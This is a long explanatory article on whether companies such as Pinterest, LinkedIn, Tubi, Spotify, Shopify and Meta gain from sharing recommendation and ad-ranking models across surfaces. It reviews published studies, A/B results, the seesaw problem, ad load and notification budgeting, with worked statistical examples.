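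The ad auction gives LinkedIn a practical reason to keep its ad ranker, CADET, separate from its other rankers. An ad's position affects its chance of a click, but the auction needs a prediction of that chance to set the position. CADET avoids this circle by making two predictions for every ad, one for the first four positions and one for those further down, and the auction uses whichever applies. Removing this feature lowered AUC by 0.61%. CADET also has to answer 99% of requests within 50 milliseconds, while search ranking is allowed half a second.

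LinkedIn's notification system combines information from more of the site. *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph that links members, content and activity. A graph neural network computes each point's embedding partly from the points connected to it, so activity in one domain can affect predictions in another. The deployed model predicted clicks and professional engagement better than models trained on a single domain. This is direct evidence that LinkedIn benefits from learning across domains, but the system is specific to notifications.

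LinkedIn's chief technology officer, Erran Berger, suggested in May 2026 that the surfaces were becoming more connected. He said engagement with the feed could influence a member's notifications, job recommendations and suggested connections, according to Social Media Today, which contrasted this with LinkedIn's earlier use of specialized models for each part of the site. But Berger did not name a shared ranker or give test results, and separate rankers can produce the same effect if they use common embeddings or features. In the published version of Feed SR, the input history contains only posts from the feed.

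## Where has Pinterest shared models across surfaces?

Pinterest shares models at both the retrieval and ranking stages, but most of these models have a separate part or a separately trained copy for each surface. Sharing has gone furthest in ads, where one early-stage ranker replaced nine. The home feed and related pins still use separate final rankers for organic content, although both rankers contain the same pretrained network.

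More than 550 million people a month use Pinterest to find and save images, which the app calls pins. They can browse a home feed, type a search, or open a pin and look through related ones. Many of the company's tests count saves, meaning the times users add a pin to a personal collection.

### What PinFM learns

Pinterest pretrains PinFM, its foundation model for user activity, then copies it into each ranker and fine-tunes it there. In *PinFM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) list LinkedIn's 360Brew among the language-model recommenders with impressive offline results, but they judged that processing these models' long prompts took too much computation. PinFM represents each pin by an identification number instead of a written description. The team also decided against distillation, because a serving model can take months to learn from a new teacher model, which slows down experiments.

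The model has more than 20 billion parameters, nearly all of them in its embedding tables. Pinterest has too many pins to give each one its own row in a table, so PinFM uses eight tables and assigns every pin to one row in each. Two pins may share a row in one table, but they are very unlikely to share all eight. The size of the tables is:

8 tables × 80 million rows × 32 numbers = 20.5 billion parameters

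The training data cover two years of activity. Each event records the time, the action, the surface and the pin. Pinterest keeps up to 16,000 events per person and splits them into segments of a few hundred. A transformer based on the design of GPT-2, an early language model, processes each segment in order and produces a list of numbers after each event. Training moves this list closer to the embedding of a pin the user later responds to positively.

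Comparing that list with every pin on the site would take too long, so training compares it with the correct pin and a sample of pins from other users' histories:

loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) )

Here s⁺ is the similarity to the correct pin, each s⁻ is the similarity to a sampled pin, and τ controls how much small differences matter. Suppose τ is 0.1, the correct pin has a similarity of 0.8, and two sampled pins have similarities of 0.5 and 0.2. The correct pin then gets 95% of the total and the loss is 0.05. If the first sampled pin also had a similarity of 0.8, the correct pin would get about half and the loss would be about 0.69.

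Pinterest applies this loss to three kinds of target. The first is the next pin, as in most sequence models. The second is every pin the user responds to positively within a window of later events, because people's interests usually last longer than one click. The third uses the same kind of window, but the model predicts from a history about as long as the ones the live rankers use, which are shorter than the training segments.

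Chen and colleagues tested these targets by counting how often users had saved or hidden the pins that the home feed ranker put in its top three. Adding the second target to the first raised saves by 0.42% and cut hides by 1.27%. Using all three raised saves by 0.95% over the first alone, but also raised hides by 2.43%. Counting every action except hides and click-throughs as a positive response, instead of only saves, cut hides by 4.1% and raised saves slightly. A choice made once in pretraining can therefore change the balance between saves and hides on a surface before its team sets any weights in the value formula.

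### Fitting PinFM into live rankers

Pinterest fine-tuned PinFM inside the home feed and related pins rankers, using three weeks of data from each surface. The learning rate for the pretrained part was about a tenth of the rate for the rest of the ranker, to keep the new data from overwriting what that part had already learned.

PinFM's pooled training did little for the home feed ranker until engineers fine-tuned the model for that surface. When Chen and colleagues added PinFM without fine-tuning, saves among the top three pins rose by only 0.10% and hides rose by 2.56%. With fine-tuning, saves rose by 3.76% and hides fell by 2.77%. PinFM is therefore still far from being one model that can rank any surface.

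The model was also more accurate when it processed the candidate pin together with the user's history. A version that used less compute, by summarizing the history without considering the candidate, raised home feed saves by 1.93% at best, about half the gain of the full version. The gap was smaller for related pins, where the gain was 1.53%, compared with 1.92% for the full version.

The full version is expensive because a ranker scores about 1,000 candidates for each user. A simple implementation would process the same history 1,000 times. Pinterest's method, the Deduplicated Cross-Attention Transformer, processes it once and reuses the results, as LinkedIn's Feed SR does. For a history of 256 events, the number of comparisons in each layer falls roughly as follows:

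simple method: 1,000 × 256² ≈ 66 million

deduplicated method: 256² + 1,000 × 256 ≈ 322,000

The number of candidates the system could score per second rose sevenfold. That is much less than the 200-fold drop in comparisons, presumably because the network does a lot of other computation.

Pinterest kept the embedding tables in the ordinary memory of separate machines, since GPU memory is scarce, and stored each number in 4 bits instead of 16. This cut the tables to 31% of their original size, from about 41 gigabytes to 13, including two extra values that record the scale of each group of 32 numbers. Offline accuracy for saves fell by 0.06%, and a two-week A/B test found no significant difference. Chen and colleagues report that the two rankers could then run PinFM at no extra cost and with slightly longer response times.

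### Results in two feeds, and the trouble with new pins

In A/B tests against the existing rankers, PinFM increased saves on both surfaces:

| Change in saves | Home feed | Related pins |
|---|---|---|
| On the surface itself | +2.60% | +2.09% |
| Across Pinterest | +1.20% | +0.72% |
| Of fresh pins | +5.70% | −0.82% |

These effects are large for a mature recommender, but they reflect several changes at once. The old rankers already processed user histories with transformers, though these had less than 0.2% as many parameters as PinFM. The tests therefore measure the benefit of a far larger, pretrained model, without isolating the benefit of pretraining on several surfaces instead of one.

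The results for fresh pins differ because Pinterest handled a weakness of PinFM differently on the two surfaces. PinFM represents pins by their identification numbers, so it has learned nothing about a new pin. An early version lowered saves of fresh pins in the home feed by about 5%. Pinterest then changed fine-tuning in three ways. It gave the candidate pin a random identification number in 10% of the examples, to train the ranker to handle unfamiliar pins. It randomly switched off much of PinFM's output for recent pins, so the ranker would rely more on other information. It also added an existing embedding based on the graph of connections between pins. In offline tests, saves of pins less than a week old went from 24% below the old ranker's level to 12% above it.

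Pinterest left these changes out of the related pins ranker because it considered the loss there acceptable. Two surfaces that share a pretrained network can therefore treat new pins quite differently, depending on how each was fine-tuned.

Pinterest can also share information about a new pin across surfaces by analyzing the pin's content. *PinCLIP* (2026) describes an embedding learned from images and text that Pinterest tested in the rankers for the home feed, related pins, search and ads. Saves rose significantly on all three organic surfaces, and saves of fresh pins rose by about 15% on related pins and search. Pinterest also tried the embedding in retrieval, comparing the text of a search query with the content of pins. The shared embedding gives every surface the same description of a pin, but each ranker still learns separately how people respond to it.

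### PinRec and its outcome budgets

PinRec, Pinterest's generative retrieval model, takes a user's history of pins and search queries and generates embeddings of pins they might want next. A search then finds real pins with nearby embeddings. On the search page, the query the user just typed becomes the last item in the history.

Engineers can steer the results toward a chosen outcome. During training, the final part of the network receives the action the user took on the next pin, so it learns to produce different embeddings for a pin the user would save and a pin the user would click. When the model runs live, the user's next action is unknown, so engineers supply the actions through a budget that divides the candidates among outcomes. One example in the *PinRec* paper allocates 40% to saves, 40% to clicks on a pin, 10% to clicks through to a website, 5% to long clicks and 5% to everything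 else. To find 1,000 candidates, the system would look for 400 near the embeddings generated for saves and 400 near those for clicks on a pin.

Offline tests suggest that the steering works. Asking for a particular outcome made the model better at finding pins that led to that outcome, by 1.9% for saves and 6.2% for clicks through to a website, but worse at finding pins that led to other outcomes. Pinterest then tried five budgets on live home feed traffic, with the share for saves ranging from zero to 80%. As that share rose, people saved more of PinRec's pins and clicked on fewer. Total home feed saves rose significantly only when the share for saves was at least 60%, while clicks rose significantly under every budget.

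The budget gives Pinterest another way to set trade-offs besides the value formula. The home feed's ranker ordered candidates as before, combining PinRec's pins with those from other retrieval methods. A budget can make pins of one kind available, but the ranker can still place them low on the page.

The first published version of the research compared three forms of PinRec with a control group that did not have it:

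| Change in the home feed test | No chosen outcome | Chosen outcomes | Chosen outcomes, several embeddings per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled sessions | +0.02% | +0.21% | +0.28% |
| Time spent on Pinterest | −0.02% | +0.16% | +0.55% |
| Clicks in the home feed | +1.87% | +4.01% | +3.33% |
| Clicks across Pinterest | +0.58% | +1.76% | +1.73% |

A session counts as fulfilled if the user clicks on a pin, saves one or visits a product's website, so despite its name this is another measure of engagement. For the two steered forms, the table gives whichever of five budgets produced the most fulfilled sessions, which probably inflates the gains slightly.

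The version in the last column generates embeddings for several future pins at once instead of one at a time. In offline tests, generating 16 embeddings per step cut the delay to about a tenth and increased the variety of pins by 21%.

In search, Pinterest tested only the variant of the model that doesn't use chosen outcomes. Saves rose by 0.84% and clicks by 1.46%. A later version of the paper reports larger gains, with 4% more saves in search and 2% more clicks across the site.

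The paper's versions also differ in how unified the model is. The first, from April 2025, reports offline evaluations for the home feed, related pins and search, but live tests only for the home feed and search. The search test also used a different variant of the model from the ones that did best in the home feed. A later version made the target surface an input to the final part of the network, which would in principle let one set of parameters serve every surface. The February 2026 revision describes pretraining on activity from all the surfaces and then fine-tuning for each one, and it adds live results for related pins. This is much closer to PinFM's approach than to a single retrieval model. The other surfaces don't benefit from what a fine-tuned version learns on its own surface until Pinterest repeats the pretraining.

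### Nine ad models become one

Pinterest went further with the light ranker for ads, which narrows the set of ads between retrieval and the final ranker. The company used to train a separate light ranker for each combination of surface and ad type. *MTMD* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model that replaced nine of these rankers across the home feed, search and related pins.

Like Instagram's retrieval networks, the model computes separate embeddings for the user and the ad, which makes it fast enough for millions of ads. The user's side has a section for each of the three surfaces. The ad's side has one section for standard ads and another for shopping ads, which are meant to lead to purchases.

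Each section combines several small networks, called experts. Some specialize in one prediction, such as a click or a click followed by more than 30 seconds on the ad. Others learn patterns shared across predictions, or across surfaces and ad types. A routing layer sets the weight of each expert. During a visit, Pinterest runs only the section for the surface the user is on, which saves computation.

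Surfaces also provide different information about users and ads. Instacart's merged model filled in missing information with default values, but Yang and colleagues considered that too crude. Their model standardizes numerical features separately for each surface or ad type and learns which features matter for each.

In offline tests, the merged model had 12% to 37% lower error than models trained on one surface and one type of ad, and it improved on them for every combination of the two. Some of the improvement probably came from the new architecture, since the older models had a simpler design. As in LinkedIn's offline test of retrieval, the score measured how closely the model agreed with the final ranker, even where the ranker was wrong.

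The A/B test is more informative because it measured what people did. The click-through rate on ads rose by 2.41% overall, and advertisers paid 1.96% less per click. The click-through rate rose more on the home feed, by 3.62%. Pinterest gave both groups the same advertising budgets, so the test could not measure any effect on revenue. The published results for search and related pins are identical on all six measures, probably because of a copying error, so it is hard to tell how much each of those surfaces gained.

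A further change had mixed effects across surfaces. Yang and colleagues rewrote the prediction of a long click as:

P(long click) = P(click) × P(long click, given a click)

Pinterest also gave click predictions a larger share of the embedding and more weight in the loss. In the home feed, the click-through rate rose by 0.61% and people hid 2.8% fewer ads. In search, the click-through rate fell by 0.18% and people hid 4.4% more ads. Some of these differences may be noise, but they illustrate a drawback of merging. With nine models, Pinterest could have adopted the change for the home feed and left search alone.

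Pinterest's merged model for predicting ad engagement also needed some separate parts. Zhan and colleagues report that engineers first combined the home feed and search, then restored separate modules and calibration layers.

### UniPinRec merges stages

UniPinRec, introduced in June 2026, extends PinRec from retrieval to light ranking. To train it to predict actions as well as the next pin, Li and colleagues at Pinterest hid 20% of the actions in each user's history and had the model predict them. For a new candidate, the action is always hidden. This approach needs only one token per event, so the history is half as long as in Meta's HSTU, which uses two.

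Training the two stages together helped ranking without harming retrieval. The joint model put 3.7% more saved pins in its top three than a model with the same architecture trained only to rank, which is a fair test of merging the stages. Its retrieval was about as accurate as PinRec's. Reusing the history from retrieval also let the system handle 64% more requests per second than running the two stages separately.

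Pinterest ran A/B tests on two surfaces. On Board More Ideas, which suggests pins to add to a user's board, saves rose by 0.95%. In notifications, people opened 0.91% more push messages, and the number of weekly users rose by 0.09%. The increase in opened messages was almost twice as large among people who had stopped using the app.

These tests do not show that a merged model beats two separate ones, because the gains include the benefit of an extra round of ranking. The control group's system sent all of PinRec's candidates straight to the later rankers, while UniPinRec retrieved two or three times as many candidates as it needed and sent them only the best. A separate light ranker might have produced similar gains, though with more computation.

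UniPinRec clearly merges stages, but the evidence that it merges surfaces is weak. In their main offline comparison, Li and colleagues trained and evaluated the model only on data from Board More Ideas. They do not say whether notifications used the same trained parameters or a separately trained model with the same design. They list search, ads and the final ranking stage as future work. In final ranking, a merged model would also have to fit Pinterest's existing systems for calibrating scores and logging training data.

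## Does learning from every surface improve predictions on each?

Pooling data from several surfaces usually helps the surfaces with little data of their own and makes little difference to the largest ones. The best evidence comes from a few controlled comparisons, most of them offline. Product launches are weaker evidence because a merged ranker is usually also larger and newer than the rankers it replaces.

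### The comparison that isolates pooling

A fair test trains two models of the same design and size, one on data from one surface and the other on data from all surfaces. It then compares their predictions on that one surface.

In Xiaohongshu's offline tests on ads, Zhang and colleagues' design reached an AUC for clicks of 0.7682 when trained on ads alone and 0.7712 when trained on ads, organic recommendation and the shop together. GenRank, an older design, reached 0.7648 when trained on ads alone. The merged model therefore beat GenRank by 0.0064, but only 0.0030 of that gain came from pooling the data.

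The amount of training can still distort a comparison between two copies of the same architecture, one trained on a single surface and the other on data pooled from many. If both copies train for the same number of steps, the pooled copy gets fewer examples from the surface of interest. It trains for longer if both copies instead go through all their data the same number of times.

The input each copy receives when making a prediction also matters. A search ranker can use a person's viewing history from the home page even if it is trained only to predict search results. A test that removes other surfaces from both the training targets and the input therefore measures two benefits together, and a company could get the benefit of the extra input without merging any rankers.

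### Tubi's unified model against its own specialists

Tubi's test is unusually informative because Salle and colleagues compared their unified model, TubiFM, with specialist versions of the same model. They used user stories, which are ordered records of watches and searches, from about 20 million viewers, who averaged 44 events in 24 sessions. They trained on 99% of the viewers and tested on the rest.

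Each specialist started from the same Llama model and followed the same training recipe, but with a reduced story:

- The specialist for titles got the watches without searches or row names.
- The specialist for rows got the row where each watch began, without titles or searches.
- The search specialist got the searches and the titles people watched from the results, but no other watches.

The table shows how often the correct answer was among a model's top eight. The outside baseline is the best standard method Tubi tried, which was HSTU for titles and rows and BM25 for search. BM25 matches the words of a query with the words of a title.

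| Task | Outside baseline | Specialist | Unified model | Relative gain over specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking titles | 41.2% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 16.9% |
| Ranking rows | 77.2% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 2.5% |
| Search | 46.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 12.1% |

For titles, the specialist accounts for about half of the unified model's lead over HSTU. The other half, 8.4 percentage points, is large compared with the 1.5 points gained by starting from Llama instead of random parameters.

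However, the specialist models also received less information. Tubi records a search at every keystroke, so someone searching for a film about fog produces the queries "f", "fo" and "fog". A single letter is nearly useless without the viewer's history, and the search specialist had no record of what the viewer had watched outside search. The unified model may also have had an advantage in ranking titles. Its prompt can either name or hide the row where the next watch begins, and Salle and colleagues do not specify which they did offline. A prompt that names a horror row reveals a lot about the next title.

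Salle and colleagues do not report results for a specialist given the full story but trained to predict only search results. That comparison would separate the benefit of using other surfaces as input from the benefit of training to predict them. Without it, the 16.9% and 12.1% are best read as the combined effect.

Three week-long A/B tests each covered millions of viewers. In search, viewing time rose by 3.9% overall and by 20% for rare and long queries. Ranking rows with the unified model raised total viewing time by 0.30%. Ranking titles with it changed total viewing time by 0.14%, which was not statistically significant, although this task had shown the largest offline gain over a specialist model.

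The mismatch probably arose because Tubi's existing system for titles was a much stronger baseline than the specialist. Matching that system with one model was still useful, since 99% of requests finished within about 200 milliseconds instead of 500. But none of the A/B tests included a specialist version of TubiFM, so they don't show how much of the live improvement came from pooling.

### When search helped recommendation at Spotify

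Penha, Vardasbi and colleagues at Spotify (2024) tested the effect of training more directly in *Bridging Search and Recommendation in Generative Retrieval*. They compared a joint model with two single-task models built on the same small language model. The input was only a query for search and only a list of past items for recommendation. The joint model had the same inputs, so any improvement had to come from what it learned in training.

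They proposed two ways in which one task might help the other. The first is a better estimate of each item's popularity. In one of their examples, an item is absent from the recommendation data but accounts for 40% of the search data. Averaging the two shares gives 20%, which is closer to the 30% share the item later has in recommendation.

Training on search queries and reading histories together also helps the model learn which items are related. If the queries "medieval setting" and "historical fiction" both lead to the same two books, joint training moves the books' embeddings closer together. The model can then recommend one to readers of the other, even if few reading histories contain both.

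To test the second idea, Penha and colleagues simulated data in which they could control how well the tasks agreed. At 100% agreement, the items people used together were also the ones that answered the same queries. The table shows recall, the share of correct items the model placed in its top ten.

| Training | Recommendation, all data | Recommendation, 65% sample | Search, all data | Search, 65% sample |
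|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task only | 0.907 | 0.717 | 0.580 | 0.320 |
| Both, 0% agreement | 0.842 | 0.732 | 0.240 | 0.200 |
| Both, 75% agreement | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| Both, 100% agreement | 0.985 | 0.897 | 0.640 | 0.380 |

Unrelated recommendation data cut search recall by more than half. With all the data, even 75% agreement between the search and recommendation data was too little to improve search. With the smaller sample, 75% agreement was enough, and it also raised recommendation recall by 0.186, compared with 0.037 with all the data. A model with less data of its own can benefit from data that is less closely related.

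On real data, the joint model usually did better, but not always. These results use the top 30 items:

| Dataset | Change in recommendation recall | Change in search recall |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | +16% | +16% |
| Spotify podcasts | +33% | +33% |
| Spotify playlists | −18% | +18% |

In the playlist data, the joint model recommended the most popular 1% of tracks better than the specialist did, but its recall for all other tracks fell by half. Penha and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the playlist titles used as search queries may have been too vague. Each title matched 36 tracks on average, so training on them may have blurred distinctions between less popular tracks.

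Having similar popularity patterns in search and recommendation did not prevent the failure. Of the three datasets, the patterns were most similar for playlists and least similar for podcasts. This fits the researchers' view that relations between items explain more of the effect than popularity does. In the podcast recommendations, search data mostly strengthened relations already in listening histories and added few new ones.

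The percentages also describe improvements to weak models. On podcasts, the joint model's recall was 0.149 for recommendation, compared with 0.280 for the best standard recommender, and 0.106 for search, compared with 0.304 for BM25. A strong single-task model would probably have gained less from training on the other task.

Conflict can also arise before the shared model starts training, from how engineers represent items. Large catalogs often have too many items for each to have its own token, so engineers give each item a short code called a semantic ID, and similar items share parts of their codes. But for search, the films that share parts should be those that fit the same description, while for recommendation they should be those with the same audience.

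Penha, D'Amico and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic IDs for Joint Generative Search and Recommendation*, tried different codes in one joint model:

| Codes based on | Search recall | Recommendation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search data | 0.072 | 0.026 |
| Recommendation data | 0.004 | 0.062 |
| Both | 0.046 | 0.049 |

They regard the third option as an effective compromise. It is clearly the most balanced, but its recall is 36% below the best for search and 21% below the best for recommendation. The test was hard because a language model wrote the queries and every film had the same number of them. Real users search more for popular films, so real search and viewing data should agree better.

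Spotify's later results are more encouraging. De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* that training on one task improved results on others in offline tests on a catalog of more than 10 million items.

### Why small surfaces gain more

At Xiaohongshu, pooling data across surfaces improved predictions for the two small businesses, the shop and ads, but did not change them for the large one. AUC for clicks rose by 0.0030 for both the shop and ads. Part of the benefit came from using more of people's history. When Zhang and colleagues removed organic activity from the trained model's input, its ad predictions got worse, whereas removing ad activity barely affected organic predictions.

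Simple statistics can explain this pattern. Suppose a company wants to estimate the click rate on a small surface with n views, and it also has N views from a large surface whose true rate differs by d. If σ² is the variance of a single outcome, the expected squared errors are:

error using the small surface alone = σ² / n

error using pooled data = σ² / (n + N) + (d × N / (n + N))²

Pooling reduces random error but introduces a bias toward the large surface. It is worthwhile when:

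d² < σ² × (1/n + 1/N)

Suppose a small surface has 1,000 views, a large one has a million, and both have click rates of about 2%. Pooling their data into a single average improves the estimate of the small surface's click rate if the true rates differ by less than about 0.44 percentage points. The large surface can gain almost nothing, because pooling adds only 0.1% to its data. Once the small surface has 100,000 views, the limit falls to about 0.05 points. A neural network can do better than this simple average, but it still needs data from the small surface to learn how that surface differs.

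Shopify found a similar imbalance between search and recommendation. In *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify*, Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues (2026) trained one model on both tasks, then repeated the training without one task's data, replacing it with more of the other's to keep the total amount of training the same. The model found 2.2% fewer of the products that people bought after a search when it was trained without recommendation data, while removing search data reduced recommendation recall by only 0.4%. Search had too little data, and its accuracy tended to decline late in training.

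### The seesaw, and what engineers did about it

Well before companies began merging surfaces, researchers knew that a shared model could improve on one task while getting worse on another. In 2020, Tang, Liu and colleagues described this in Tencent's video recommender and called it the seesaw phenomenon, in *Progressive Layered Extraction (PLE)*. They were predicting whether a person would watch a video past a minimum time and what share of it the person would watch. Both predictions concerned the same service, so the conflict was between tasks rather than surfaces.

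Tang and colleagues compared several shared designs with single-task models that had the same network structure and training examples. They then ran a four-week A/B test, one of the few live comparisons with such a baseline. Positive numbers in the table are improvements.

| Design | Passing the minimum time (AUC) | Share watched (squared error) | Total watch time, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lower layers shared | −0.0047 | +0.00002 | −1.79% |
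| Sluice network | +0.0038 | −0.0008 | +1.29% |
| Shared experts (MMOE) | +0.0016 | +0.0001 | +1.73% |
| Shared and separate experts (PLE) | +0.0044 | +0.0013 | +3.57% |

The relation between the two tasks varied from case to case. On Wi-Fi, some videos started automatically, so a play was weaker evidence of a person's interest than a deliberate click. The sluice network could not adjust to this because it combined information from the two tasks in fixed proportions. MMOE could change the weights of its experts, but both tasks used all the experts and ended up with similar weights.

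PLE gives each task some experts of its own alongside the shared ones:

input for task A = Σ (weight × output), summed over task A's experts and the shared experts

A gate calculates new weights for each example. In the simplest version, errors on task B can change the shared experts but not task A's own experts. The full version stacks several layers and separates the tasks gradually.

Later designs, such as *HiNet* (2023), Pinterest's merged ad ranker and Xiaohongshu's gate, applied the same idea to surfaces. *HiNet* separates information by surface, then by task. Separate parts are still needed. *Multi Interests for Joint Search-Recommendation Modeling* (2026) uses a PLE layer, and replacing it with a plain network made the model significantly less accurate.

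Shopify's engineers started from a jointly trained model and fine-tuned one copy on both recommendation and search, and other copies on only one of the two. The recommendation-only copy had 1.7% higher recall than the copy fine-tuned on both, a gap that Kangaspunta and colleagues call the "unification tax". The search-only copy had no detectable advantage.

They then distilled both specialists into one student, with the search specialist teaching it on search examples and the recommendation specialist on recommendation examples. The student recovered the 1.7% without a detectable loss in search. Its recall for products new to the buyer was 10% higher than the joint copy's. Some of this may be due to the teachers' extra training. The student is still an experiment, and Shopify uses task-specific models in production.

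### When to expect a gain, and how far to trust the published ones

Pooling data across surfaces is most promising when a surface has little data, the same people and items appear on the other surfaces, and items that go together on one surface also go together on the rest. *Dear Algo* (2026) draws similar conditions from earlier research, and the system it describes keeps retrieval and ranking separate for search and recommendation. These conditions are easier to meet when merging the stages of one recommender than when merging surfaces, because the stages share the same people and items. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) reports that training retrieval and two ranking stages together improved all three, with architecture, size and data held equal.

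Pooling data across surfaces is most likely to hurt predictions when the surfaces group items differently and the network has no separate parts for learning those differences. A surface with plenty of its own data has the least to gain from pooling, so even a small conflict with other surfaces can make its predictions worse.

Published studies probably make pooling look better than it is. Most come from companies describing their own systems, and a team whose merged model failed has little reason to write a paper. Suppose 20 companies tried pooling, it had no real effect at any of them, and each measured the effect with a typical random error of 0.2%. About ten would measure a gain, and if only those published, the average published gain would be about 0.16%.

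Companies also choose which surfaces to merge, and presumably start with the ones they expect to be compatible. Instacart's browsing pages, for example, had more in common than a search page and a notification would. The failures that companies do publish tend to be side results in papers about a success, like the playlist recommendations at Spotify and the neutral test at Tubi. Kangaspunta and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each model in their specialist comparison only once and evaluated it on a benchmark that had also guided their design choices.

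These biases cast more doubt on the size of the gains than on which tasks gain most. At both Xiaohongshu and Shopify, data-poor tasks gained more than data-rich ones. Selective publication would inflate results in general, but it would not obviously produce that difference.

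## What is maximized across surfaces, and who sets the trade-offs?

Surfaces that share a model can still have their own value formulas, ad levels and notification limits. The common practice of judging changes by their effect on the whole app links these surfaces more than the shared model does. Control is most centralized in notifications, where several companies each use a single system to decide how often to interrupt a person.

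### Shared predictions, separate decisions

Suppose one model serves a feed, an ad slot and a notification channel, and on each it predicts a 5% chance that a person will click on an item about trail shoes. The feed multiplies the 5% by its weight on clicks and adds the result to the item's score. The ad auction multiplies it by the advertiser's bid, so at $2 per click, showing the ad is worth 10 cents. The notification channel requires a minimum of, say, 8%, so it sends nothing.

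If a better version of the model raises the prediction to 9%, the item moves up the feed, the ad view becomes worth 18 cents and the notification goes out, even though nobody has changed a weight, a bid or a limit. A shared predictor can therefore change what people see on every surface at once while each surface keeps its own objective.

Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, uses a small version of this arrangement. It trains one model to predict clicks on emails and taps on push notifications, with the channel as an input. A separate budget then determines how many notifications to send. Pinterest uses a larger version, in which the home feed and related pins share a pretrained network but treat new pins in different ways.

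In advertising, each advertiser sets part of the objective by choosing which outcome to pay for. This choice can matter a great deal. According to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), an option that optimizes for purchases caused by the ad produced 24% more of them than Meta's standard method.

### When surfaces draw on the same attention

Someone with 20 minutes to spend on an app cannot give all of them to both the feed and the shop. A gain on one surface may therefore come partly from another. For any total, such as minutes or saves, the accounting is:

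whole-app change = s × (change on the surface) + (1 − s) × (change elsewhere)

Here s is the surface's share of the total before the change. Li and colleagues report that when Pinterest tested UniPinRec on Board More Ideas, saves rose by 0.95% on that surface and by 0.08% across the site. If s was 8.4%, the surface's own gain would explain the whole site-wide rise. If s was 15%, that gain alone would have raised site-wide saves by 0.14%, which would mean that people saved slightly fewer pins elsewhere. Pinterest has not published the share, so the result fits either case.

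Improving recommendations on one surface can also increase use of others. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a change to Pinterest's related pins that took into account whether people would return to a pin they had saved. Time spent on related pins rose by 0.53%, and time on people's own profiles, where they look at saved pins, rose by 0.68%. Time in the whole app rose by 0.39% and the number of active users by 0.1%. The new model changed recommendations only on related pins, so a test that measured only that surface would have missed much of the benefit.

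Companies deal with both possibilities by measuring effects on the whole app in A/B tests. Kuaishou, a Chinese video service, tested a new model that ranks only push notifications, but judged it by app-wide results as well as clicks. *HGenPush* (2026) reports a 1.577% higher click rate, 0.181% more daily users and 0.148% more time spent in the app.

Sometimes a treatment has to cover several surfaces. To measure the value of new content, Pinterest showed one group of users only pins created before the experiment began, across the home feed, related pins and search. If the restriction had covered only search, these users might have found new pins in their feed. The other group could see new pins, but Pinterest removed an equal number of pins at random so that the group would not benefit just from having more to choose from. It removed the same pins for every request, which kept the comparison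 consistent (*PinEqualizer*, 2026).

Many companies combine their measures into one number to decide which changes to launch. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The standard problem they discuss is how to predict a ranking change's effect on daily users six months later from seven days of clicks, likes and return visits. Large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, so the number they use will influence many decisions.

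If launches depend on total visits, the search and feed teams gain nothing by taking visits from each other. However, such a metric only selects among changes the teams have already built. Each ranker may still train on its own surface's labels, and each team still decides which ideas to try. The workshop's participants also described estimated long-term effects as one of several inputs to a launch decision, alongside costs and benefits that company totals leave out.

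### How many ads, and for whom

Ads compete directly with organic posts for places in a feed. The auction determines which ad fills a place, but the ad load, the share of what people see that is ads, is set separately and varies by surface. In January 2026, Meta planned to keep the ad load low in WhatsApp's Status feature in the near term while it worked on formats and performance there.

Meta can also earn more without raising the average ad load by moving ads between users and between sessions. For example, if two people each see ten ads, and the first clicks on 5% of ads and the second on 1%, they produce a total of 0.6 clicks on average.

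| Change | Ads shown to each | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 10 | 0.60 |
| Raise ad load by 10% | 11 and 11 | 0.66 |
| Move five ads to the first person | 15 and 5 | 0.80 |

Moving the ads raises clicks by a third, assuming the first person's click rate doesn't fall as they see more ads. The same applies across one person's sessions, since someone may welcome ads while shopping and ignore them while reading messages from friends.

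In the second half of 2025, redistributing ads across users and sessions on Facebook had nearly four times the revenue effect of increasing ad load. Meta gave neither amount, and the ratio could easily be that high if it barely raised ad load. Still, the comparison suggests that deciding when to show an ad has become a more important source of revenue than showing more ads. Redistribution also makes average ad load less informative about what individuals experience. In the example, the average stays at ten, but the first person sees 50% more ads.

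Organic ranking also affects ad revenue, even when it doesn't predict ad clicks, because people who stay longer see more ads. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta showed 18% more ads than a year earlier and attributed the growth mainly to more users and engagement, and to a lesser degree to changes in ad load. Improvements that raised views of organic posts and videos on Facebook by 7% had the largest quarterly revenue effect of any Facebook product launches in two years.

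In the July 2026 remarks where Meta announced its planned joint model for ads and organic content, it still described optimizing the level of ads as a separate line of work. Even with such a model, somebody would have to decide how much engagement with organic posts to give up for a dollar of ad revenue.

The choice of ad load is difficult to test because people adjust to changes in it slowly. In an experiment on the music service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. A company that sets its ad load from a two-month test could miss more than half the response.

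### Two teams and one planner

Unlike other surfaces, notifications prompt visits as well as supplying content for them. In the talk *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest*, Zhao, an engineer at the company, credited better control of notifications with a rise of about 2% in the site's daily users. He said this gain was a tenth of the daily use that notifications generated, which implies that notifications accounted for roughly a fifth of daily users.

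Every surface's team has a reason to send notifications, but all the teams depend on the same user's patience. A user who turns off notifications because of too many video suggestions may also miss a reply to a comment. *Should I send this notification?* (2022), about Twitter's system, points out that a recommender optimized only for the immediate response will always send, because any harm comes later.

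A simple example shows what central control might change. Suppose the chance that a person opens a notification falls with the total number sent in a week:

chance of an open = 0.6 − 0.05 × total sent

Two teams, one for videos and one for a shop, each decide how many messages to send, and each counts only its own opens. If the video team sends four, the shop team gets 4 × (0.6 − 0.05 × 8) = 0.8 opens by also sending four, but only 0.75 by sending three or five. The video team faces the same choice, so both settle on four and get 1.6 opens in total.

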